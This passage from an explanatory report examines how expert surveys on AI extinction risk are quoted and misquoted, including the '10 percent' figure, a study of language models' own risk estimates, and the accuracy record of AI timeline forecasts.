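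Both comparisons have a weakness. None of the 3,000 centuries contained a superintelligence, so forecasters can learn a good deal from humanity's record about asteroids and volcanoes but very little about AI. The extinct mammals, like Carlsmith's chimpanzees, played no part in creating humans. A forecaster's choice between these two histories can change the estimate more than any of the short-term questions the project found, and forecasters would not have found a better precedent with another month of discussion.

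## The figure of ten percent and how it is misread

When people say that experts put the risk of extinction from AI at "10 percent", the figure may be the probability that experts gave or the share of experts who gave a particular answer. Surveys of AI researchers produce both kinds of number, often from the same question, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Four statements and their sources

At least four statements circulate under this figure. The nearest results come from ESPAI, the survey of people who publish at leading AI venues.

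| Statement | Nearest result | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The typical expert gives a 10 percent chance | Median of 10% in 2022 and 2023 for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | For this wording only; the general question had a median of 5% |
| About half of experts give at least 10 percent | 48% in 2022 for an extremely bad outcome of HLMI; 38% to 51% in 2023, depending on the question | Yes for 2022, and for some of the 2023 questions |
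| A tenth of experts give 25 percent or more | One in ten in 2023 for an extremely bad outcome of HLMI | Yes |
| A tenth of experts believe extinction will happen | 9% in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI at least a 50% chance | No |

The statements about the typical expert and about half of experts are nearly the same. If the median answer is 10 percent, at least half of the answers must be 10 percent or higher, and at least half must be 10 percent or lower. The same data therefore support both the claim that half of AI researchers see a risk of 10 percent or more and the claim that half see a risk of 10 percent or less.

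In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more when asked about loss of control, 47 percent when asked the general question, and 41 percent when asked about the next 100 years. "About half" is fair for the first two figures but somewhat high for the third.

The median was also 10 percent among AI risk specialists in the 2021 survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the figure rose to about 25 percent assuming nobody made a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. The specialists' 10 percent therefore allowed for some success in preventing one. Their individual answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent.

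The claim that a tenth of experts believe extinction will happen has the weakest support. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent (about 50 of 559 respondents) in 2022. Anyone who answered exactly 50 percent thought the outcome was as likely as not, and so did not believe that it would happen. The question also assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and it mentioned extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

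The general extinction question may have produced a higher share. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90 percent of answers in ESPAI's 2023 data ran from 0 to 70 percent. So at least one respondent in twenty answered 70 percent or higher, and a tenth could well have answered 50 percent or higher. But this question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment and had no deadline, so even a 10 percent share would not show that a tenth of researchers expect everyone to die.

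### Three groups with the same average

The mean hides the difference between one very worried expert and a group that is worried together. Here are three imaginary groups of ten experts:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% | Share giving at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1%, one says 91% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Five say 1%, five say 19% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
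| All ten say 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

A newspaper could report that experts put the risk at 10 percent for any of three groups of ten experts, because each group's mean estimate is 10 percent. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 91, it makes sense to ask what the one knows or has got wrong. If all ten say 10 percent, the whole group shares the concern. If five say 1 percent and five say 19, the mean and median are both 10, although nobody gave that answer.

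A mean probability is also the share of people who are sure of an outcome only if everyone answers 0 or 100 percent. If nine experts say 0 and one says 100, the mean is 10 percent, and a tenth of the experts are sure of extinction. Opinion polls work like this because each person either supports a party or doesn't. Researchers asked about extinction mostly choose numbers in between, but readers used to polls will naturally take "18 percent" to mean 18 people in a hundred.

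The mean answer to ESPAI's general question in 2023 was well above the median, as in the group with one alarmed member. But nearly half of the respondents gave at least 10 percent, so the worry was not confined to a few people.

### Press reports of the surveys

In 2015 the security company Sophos covered the poll by Müller and Bostrom in a blog post titled *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'*. Respondents had given "existential catastrophe" a mean probability of 18 percent, but Sophos reported that about 18 percent of experts believed AI would one day pose an existential threat.

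Readers cannot tell from the published mean of 18 percent how many respondents expected a catastrophe. If every respondent had answered 18 percent, none would have given it at least an even chance. If 36 percent of them had answered 50 percent and the rest 0, the mean would also have been 18 percent. The share who gave a catastrophe at least an even chance could therefore have been anything from zero to 36 percent.

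Sophos then tried to allow for the people who had not replied, reasoning that even if all of them were optimists, one in twenty prominent AI researchers would still expect "the end of days". The arithmetic is roughly right, since 18 percent of the 31 percent who replied is 5.6 percent of those invited. But the poll had never measured what share of researchers expected that outcome.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts warned against the same mistake in March 2023. The median of 5 percent, she wrote, does not mean that about 5 percent of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome, which would be much less alarming. News reports on the next wave, in January 2024, made other mistakes:

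- Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance". The survey found that 58 percent gave at least 5 percent, and many of them gave far more. Semafor also described the 58 percent as those who agreed that AI could have catastrophic consequences. At least 64 percent must have thought so, because that many gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes.
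- Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median as a single estimate that the scientists shared. It also attached the 5 percent to AI becoming uncontrollable, although the question about loss of control had a median of 10. And it reported that roughly half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when they had in fact given an extremely bad outcome at least 5 percent.
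- IFLScience called the 5 percent the mean, which understated the average answer by a factor of about three.

Leaving out "at least" makes researchers sound less worried than they were, but leaving out disempowerment makes them sound more worried about extinction than the survey can show.

Some reports got the probability right. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported that a majority of respondents saw "a 5% or greater chance", though it replaced high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with superintelligence. A Scientific American article attacking the survey also reported that half of the respondents predicted 5 percent or more.

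### "The AI Dilemma"

The best-known use of the figure comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that had campaigned mainly against the harms of social media. In early 2023 they gave a talk to leaders in media, government and business in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The Center's podcast version, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), gives as its first takeaway that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction through an "inability to control AI" at 10 percent or more.

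The phrase about inability to control AI shows that the figure comes from ESPAI's 2022 loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10 percent. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists this result directly below the general question, which had a median of 5 percent. Harris and Raskin quoted the higher result without mentioning the lower one.

Their sentence also left out that respondents had estimated the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It attributed the estimate to "AI researchers" in general, though only 17 percent of those contacted had replied to the survey.

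Critics focused on the small number of responses. *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), a hostile opinion piece in The Daily Beast, recounts that the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris about a survey that had not been peer reviewed and a single question that drew around 150 responses. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." The piece adds that only 3 percent of the 4,271 researchers contacted, and 20 percent of those who took part, had answered the question.

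AI Impacts put the question to a random subset of participants, and most never saw it, but the criticism makes it sound as if four out of five had refused to answer. The critics also seem to have counted answers to the wrong question, since the general version had 149 answers, or 20 percent of the 738 participants, while the loss-of-control version had 162.

A random sample of 162 is small but usable. When about half of such a sample gives a certain answer, the margin of error is

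1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162) = 0.077,

or about 8 percentage points either way. The loss-of-control question drew 661 answers in 2023, four times as many, and 51 percent of those respondents gave at least 10 percent. The small sample had not misled Harris and Raskin. Their choice of question made more difference, and so might the views of the researchers who ignored the whole survey, which a larger random subset of participants could not have revealed.

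Raskin also used a better-supported version. In a television interview with Raskin, transcribed in the forum post *Video Link*, Lester Holt said he had cited a survey in which nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the question about the outcomes of HLMI, where 48 percent of the 559 respondents gave that answer. When Holt asked for his own view, Raskin replied, "I don't know!"

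Harris and Raskin compared the situation to boarding an aircraft when half of the engineers who built it think there is a 10 percent chance it will crash. Harris repeated the comparison in a New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others. The Daily Beast quotes the computer scientist Noah Giansiracusa, who called it "wildly misleading", and several blunter reactions.

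The comparison with aircraft engineers is misleading about the kind of knowledge involved. Engineers estimating the risk of one flight on a given day can draw on tests and the records of earlier flights. ESPAI's respondents were guessing about machines that nobody had built, with no time limit on the prediction. The comparison also leaves out the quarter of respondents in 2022 who gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI no chance.

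However, the comparison does not depend much on the 10 percent figure. Few passengers would board if half the engineers put the chance of a crash at 1 percent. If the argument for caution works, it also works with ESPAI's median of 5 percent, so Harris and Raskin had little reason to choose the higher number.

The claim changed further as others repeated it. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quoted Harris correctly but left the probability out of the headline. The headline is wrong even about how many researchers think AI "could" cause extinction, since about three quarters of the respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome some chance.

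The same article mentions that 36 percent of AI scientists in another survey believed AI could cause a nuclear-level catastrophe. This number does give a share of people. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 researchers in computational linguistics said whether they found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone could agree while putting the probability at 2 percent, so the 36 percent cannot be compared with ESPAI's medians.

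People still cite the 2022 results. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, correctly says that 48 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But it describes a survey of 738 conference attendees, when 559 people answered this question and AI Impacts had selected them because they had written papers, whether or not they attended. The figure's age matters more, because the share was 38 percent when AI Impacts asked 2,704 researchers the same question in 2023.

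### A tenth of experts within 30 years

In another version, about 10 percent of experts expect superintelligence to threaten human extinction within 30 years. This version appears to have no source. Neither the 2012/13 poll nor ESPAI asked for the probability of extinction within 30 years, so neither could have produced this figure.

The closest match is Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 estimate, which Snoswell and colleagues repeat as a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades. Someone may have turned one man's probability ("a leading expert gives it 10 percent") into a share of experts ("10 percent of leading experts"), but this is only a guess. People also easily drop the deadline when they repeat such estimates. In September 2026 Axios gave Hinton's range without the 30-year deadline, a few lines after Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent for the next decade.

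The word "threaten" makes the claim hard to test. If it covers a 10 percent chance of disaster, the share of experts who think humanity is under threat is probably well above a tenth. If it means that extinction is more likely than not, the share should be much smaller, and the 2022 survey allows a rough estimate of it.

In that survey, 9 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance, assuming HLMI and with no time limit. A respondent with consistent beliefs could not think such an outcome more likely within 30 years than their answer to this question. To give it at least an even chance within 30 years, a respondent who answered 60 percent would have to be at least 83 percent sure that HLMI would arrive, and the disaster follow, by then, since 0.83 × 0.6 is about 0.5. In the survey's combined forecast, HLMI had only an even chance of arriving within about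 37 years. The most worried respondents may have expected it sooner than the rest, but probably only a few percent of the sample would have given a disaster within 30 years an even chance. This estimate relies on the question about outcomes, which drew lower probabilities than the questions about extinction.

### The answers of 241 language models

On 6 November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question, word for word. He asked each model five times at every available reasoning setting and averaged the answers. The median across models at their default settings was 10.0 percent.

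| | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 241 language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0–70% | 3.5–15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models agreed far more closely than the researchers did. Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, so they should not be counted as 241 further opinions in favour of 10 percent. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published polls and articles about them. In 18 percent of the answers, the model's explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk suggests that the figure reflects an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

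A model that had memorised the result for this question would have answered 5 percent, or perhaps 16. Ten percent is the median answer to the question about loss of control, the figure from "The AI Dilemma", and the bottom of Hinton's range. The models also named loss of control as the most likely cause of a catastrophe in 88 percent of their answers. They may therefore be reproducing the number that people repeat most often, whichever question it came from, though Kauk's data cannot confirm this.

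Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0 percent at the lowest prices to 13.2 percent at the highest. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate, but it raised the upper end of the range that the models gave as plausible. Kauk leaves open whether the more capable models have some knowledge of their own abilities. Their estimates may also be higher simply because they absorbed more of the literature on AI risk.

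Newer models agreed more closely with one another than older ones did, though their estimates were no higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released on or after that date. Kauk notes that shared training data could also explain the closer agreement, and suggests testing whether the answers persist in models trained without the published estimates.

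An easier test would be to give the same models ESPAI's loss-of-control question. That wording doubled researchers' median answer from 5 to 10 percent. If the models' output were still 10 percent, it would probably be a stock figure for AI risk in general that depends little on the event in the question.

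## How well experts have forecast AI

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result, but people have made other predictions about AI since the 1950s, and the dates for many of them have passed. Some of the earliest predictions put human-level AI much too early, while forecasters in the 2020s expected several abilities, especially in mathematics, to arrive much later than they did.

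### What a missed date shows

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, so a single forecast provides very little evidence about it.

The typical respondent to Müller and Bostrom's 2012/13 poll gave a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by 2022. HLMI did not exist by then, an outcome the respondent had considered 90 percent likely. A sceptic who gave HLMI a 1 percent chance by 2022 would have considered its absence 99 percent likely. Since 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by only 11 to 10. If HLMI had arrived, that person should have favoured the typical respondent by 10 to 1.

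We could reasonably doubt a forecaster who gave 29 independent events a 10 percent chance each and saw none of them happen, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have less than a 5 percent chance of such a run (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). The poll's 170 replies do not amount to 170 independent tests, since they all concern the arrival of the same kind of machine. Forecasts of extinction are similarly hard to refute. Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 estimate gave humanity an 80 to 90 percent chance of being alive in 2054, so survival until then would not show that the estimate was wrong.

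Good calibration also does not show that a forecaster is skilled. Where it rains one day in ten, someone who says "10 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which days will be wet. A high rate of correct answers can mislead too, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. It is more useful to compare forecasters with each other, or with simple rules, on the same events.

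### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Even excluding dates after 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years. More than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet passed.

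It can be reasonable for the predicted date of human-level AI to keep moving later, though this can also suggest that people are not really predicting anything. If someone thinks human-level AI has a 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year, she should expect an even chance within about 23 years, since 0.97²³ is about 0.5. If 20 years pass without it and she has learned nothing new, she should again say 23 years. A receding date counts more against people who named a firm one.

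The 2014 paper also repeats a finding from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) that experts' predictions were no different from other people's. That finding rested on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column showed whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", and the analysis had apparently treated it as a list of experts. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

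Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Among researchers working on general AI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. The cluster remains after the correction, but it is much weaker among other AI researchers, and the groups are small.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of a collection of AI predictions, with 65 entries. Predictions from before and after 2000 seem to put human-level AI similarly far ahead, which is not very surprising because most were made within 20 years of one another. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, all placing human-level AI less than 30 years away. Public predictions also gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting forecasts are more eager to announce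 them.

Armstrong and colleagues were not surprised by the poor record. Research on expert judgement suggests that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and at problems they can break into parts. Forecasters get almost no feedback on predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, and none on predictions of extinction.

Strong credentials did not make forecasts much more accurate either. In 1955 four leading scientists proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College in which ten men would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that the field's optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus by any reasonable standard,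 but was less reliable.

### A date that moved 13 years in 14 months

ESPAI has put the same questions about dates to similar groups of researchers several times. Grace and colleagues report these years for an even chance of each milestone:

| Wave | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

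The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months before October 2023. Experts put HLMI about 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, whereas older predictions tended to stay a fixed number of years ahead.

The obvious cause of the shift to earlier dates is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and forecasters ought to change their minds when they see something new. Neither the larger sample in 2023 nor the form of the question explains the shift. Even when asked the version of the question that produced later dates, respondents in 2023 forecast HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the combined figure from 2022.

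The size of the change in the HLMI date is harder to justify. For the 32 specific tasks in both waves, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the average date moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the tasks moved later. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so a one-year shift is proportionally larger than it looks, but the expected wait still shrank by closer to a tenth for the typical task, compared with about a third for HLMI. Respondents do not seem to have based the HLMI date on their expectations about particular abilities. The date for the automation of all occupations, which is nearly the same event as HLMI, moved even more erratically, first 28 years later and then 48 years earlier.

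These opinions are unsettled. The forecast moved from 2060 in the summer of 2022 to 2047 by the autumn of 2023, and it may change again just as quickly.

Expert forecasts can look steadier when the same panel answers the same question repeatedly. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average among experts who had also answered nine months earlier rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. However, the scale is so coarse that an expert could move her date for human-level AI a decade earlier and still give the same rating.

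### Two Millennium Prize problems in one autumn

In 2023 ESPAI asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave an even chance of this happening within 27 years, by 2050. AI reached this milestone three years after the survey.

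On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, building on a strategy by two Spanish mathematicians. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations behind Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, endorsed the result the day after the announcement.

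The first proof matches the survey's question more closely, because Alpöge played such a large part in the second. Either way, the forecast was far off. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50 percent chance over 27 years would mean about 7 percent for the first three (1 − 0.5^(3/27) = 0.074). Events with a 7 percent chance do happen, but this one is much stronger evidence against the forecast than the absence of HLMI in 2022. A forecaster who had given the event a 50 percent chance by 2026 would have assigned it about seven times the probability implied by the survey.

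Respondents also gave an even chance that by 2045 AI would prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The 2026 proofs meet that standard too, but this is hardly a separate error, because underestimating AI's mathematical ability would make both forecasts too late. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it reached either mathematical milestone. That gap was wrong, since AI had not written a bestseller by 2006.

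Later forecasts did better. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The bottom quartile of experts gave 30 percent and the top quartile 81 percent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, so for an event that happens the median forecast scores 0.4² = 0.16, the low one 0.49 and the high one 0.04. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters, gave a median date of December 2035. Its conditions were stricter, though, because the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof.

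Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why such dates are hard to predict. They distinguished "grind", where more work brings steady progress, from "insight", where someone needs an unexpected idea, and asked how anyone could predict when the hypothesis would be solved. In August 2026, three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", which may well have been true. If human-level AI also depends on insight, a lack of visible progress towards it is poor evidence that it is far away.

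Famous cases of AI surprising forecasters are a biased sample, because few people report on a milestone that AI has failed to reach. Respondents in later waves of ESPAI gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 wave, so researchers apparently came to think their colleagues had been too optimistic about most of them. A list of questions fixed in advance is a fairer test than the famous cases.

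### Scores from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides such a list. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025, and four of those concerned AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how much probability each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
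| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters underestimated AI more than the experts did on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give about 0.002 for the experts and 0.00003 for the superforecasters, a ratio of roughly 65 to one in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they were one surprise, the ratio would be only between two and four to one, as it is for each question separately. The experts clearly did better on AI, but four related questions are not enough to establish by how much.

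The experts lost this advantage on the other questions, which left the groups about level overall. For example, they expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Some experts may have expected rapid change in every technology, which would make their forecasts more accurate on AI questions but less accurate on climate ones.

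Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending current trends, did at least as well as the typical participant from either group. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Participants beat educated members of the public by a wide margin, and the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast. That is some support for polling many people instead of asking one famous scientist, though perhaps not about AI, where participants' errors all pointed the same way.

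The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of catastrophe by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Only four of the 38 questions were about AI, which is too few to show whether people who forecast AI well are more worried about it. The next large group of questions will not have answers until 2030.

### Forecasts made in 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

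People who quote these dates often leave out the assumption that such AI will arrive this century. If the chance of that is 80 percent, and the chance of arrival by 2050 under that assumption is 50 percent, then the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast reached 75 percent in 2065, which would make the overall chance 60 percent by then, so it would pass 50 percent between 2050 and 2065.

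At least one of the panel's short-range forecasts looked too cautious before the survey had closed. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects far faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one member's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reported that every author thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development.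 They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). Definitions account for some of this gap, since the panel's version of AGI includes a cost limit and requires majority agreement. But the AI Futures Project describes a more capable machine and still expects it sooner. Some panelists may also have changed their minds since May, because they answered before either Millennium Prize proof appeared. The project's forecasters are a handful of people who chose to spend their careers on the possibility of very fast progress.

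*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that the project's own researchers moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Most of the other forecasters in the comparison did the same, and everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. They may have been responding to the same news or to one another, and in either case their revisions are not independent evidence.

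The most aggressive forecast, that AI will outdo experts at virtually every task before 2028, will soon prove right or wrong. Suppose one person gives it a 50 percent chance and another gives it 5 percent. If it proves wrong, the result will favour the second person's estimate by about two to one (0.95 ÷ 0.5). If it proves right, the result will favour the first person's estimate by ten to one (0.5 ÷ 0.05).

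### Early arrival and the risk of extinction

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) notes that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof is the beginning of superintelligence. Superintelligence requires more than proving theorems, but forecasters who thought such proofs were decades away may be wrong about other abilities too. Their record is a reason to expect superintelligence earlier than the surveys suggest, although the Dartmouth proposal is a warning against assuming that progress will continue.

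An earlier forecast for HLMI raises the estimated risk of extinction within 30 years, but not above the probability that HLMI has an extremely bad outcome. ESPAI's median for that probability is 5 percent. The risk is therefore at most 2.5 percent if HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 30 years, and at most 5 percent if it is certain to arrive by then.

To give an estimate above 5 percent, a forecaster has to think that HLMI, if it arrives, has more than a 5 percent chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. An early arrival might seem more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare, but that is an argument about safety, and a record of predicting test scores or theorems can't confirm it. ESPAI's respondents seem to have treated timing and danger as separate questions. Their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while their median probability of an extremely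 bad outcome stayed at 5 percent.

How much sceptics should change their minds therefore depends on why they were sceptical. Those who thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about have a weaker case now. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project mostly had other reasons, since they already expected AI to surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields this century.

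## How much weight expert polls deserve

Forecasters can revise their dates for superintelligence by watching what AI systems do each year, but those observations don't help them estimate the chance that superintelligence, once it exists, kills everyone. Critics doubt that anyone's percentage for that event means much, and several of their reasons would still apply if every AI researcher had answered the polls.

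### Probabilities without past cases

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by counting past cases, calculating from a theory, or pointing to her forecasting record. They think all three methods fail for extinction from AI.

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk by counting the accidents of similar drivers. Deciding which drivers are similar takes judgment, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The lack of past cases doesn't support a low estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential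 risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction. But that line would describe present technology, not the machines people are worried about.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate how often a huge asteroid should hit. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a similar law connecting a machine's abilities with the chance that it escapes control.

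A forecaster's good record is little help in judging her estimates of rare dangers, because the usual scoring rules barely penalise exaggerating them. Suppose she gives 1 percent to an event whose true probability is one in a million, overstating it ten-thousandfold. If the penalty is the squared error, this raises her average penalty by about 0.01² = 0.0001 per question, the same as saying 51 percent about a fair coin. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one of them never goes below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the better one came out ahead, an organiser would need on the order of a trillion forecasts. A logarithmic rule would reduce this to about a hundred million, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0 and is wrong, so unsure forecasters have a reason to give higher estimates.

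Philip Tetlock, who helped run the 2022 tournament, had accepted much of this years earlier. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 passage in which he and the risk analyst Nassim Taleb wrote that nobody knew how to design a tournament to test probabilities below 1 percent.

The scoring problem is serious for a superforecaster who says 0.38 percent. It is much less serious for Geoffrey Hinton, because organisers can easily test whether events that someone calls 10 percent likely happen a tenth of the time. The difficulty with Hinton's figure is that skill at forecasting other subjects may not carry over to this one. These problems make every estimate less reliable, including the reassuringly low ones.

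Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk. They argue that a state owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a guess does not provide one. They do not object to companies using the estimates, and they think forecasts of AI progress can be useful to governments too. But they say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply average researchers' answers.

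Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that governments have to guess anyway, because deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it means guessing the size of its benefits and harms. She would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a similar point in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says people at congressional hearings on AI tend to assume that the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large they think it is.

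Grace is right that leaving AI alone is also a bet. That doesn't mean a minister should act on the survey's median, and she doesn't claim it does. She also defends the survey by saying that its answers disprove the old belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. This defence is stronger because it doesn't require anyone's estimate to be accurate.

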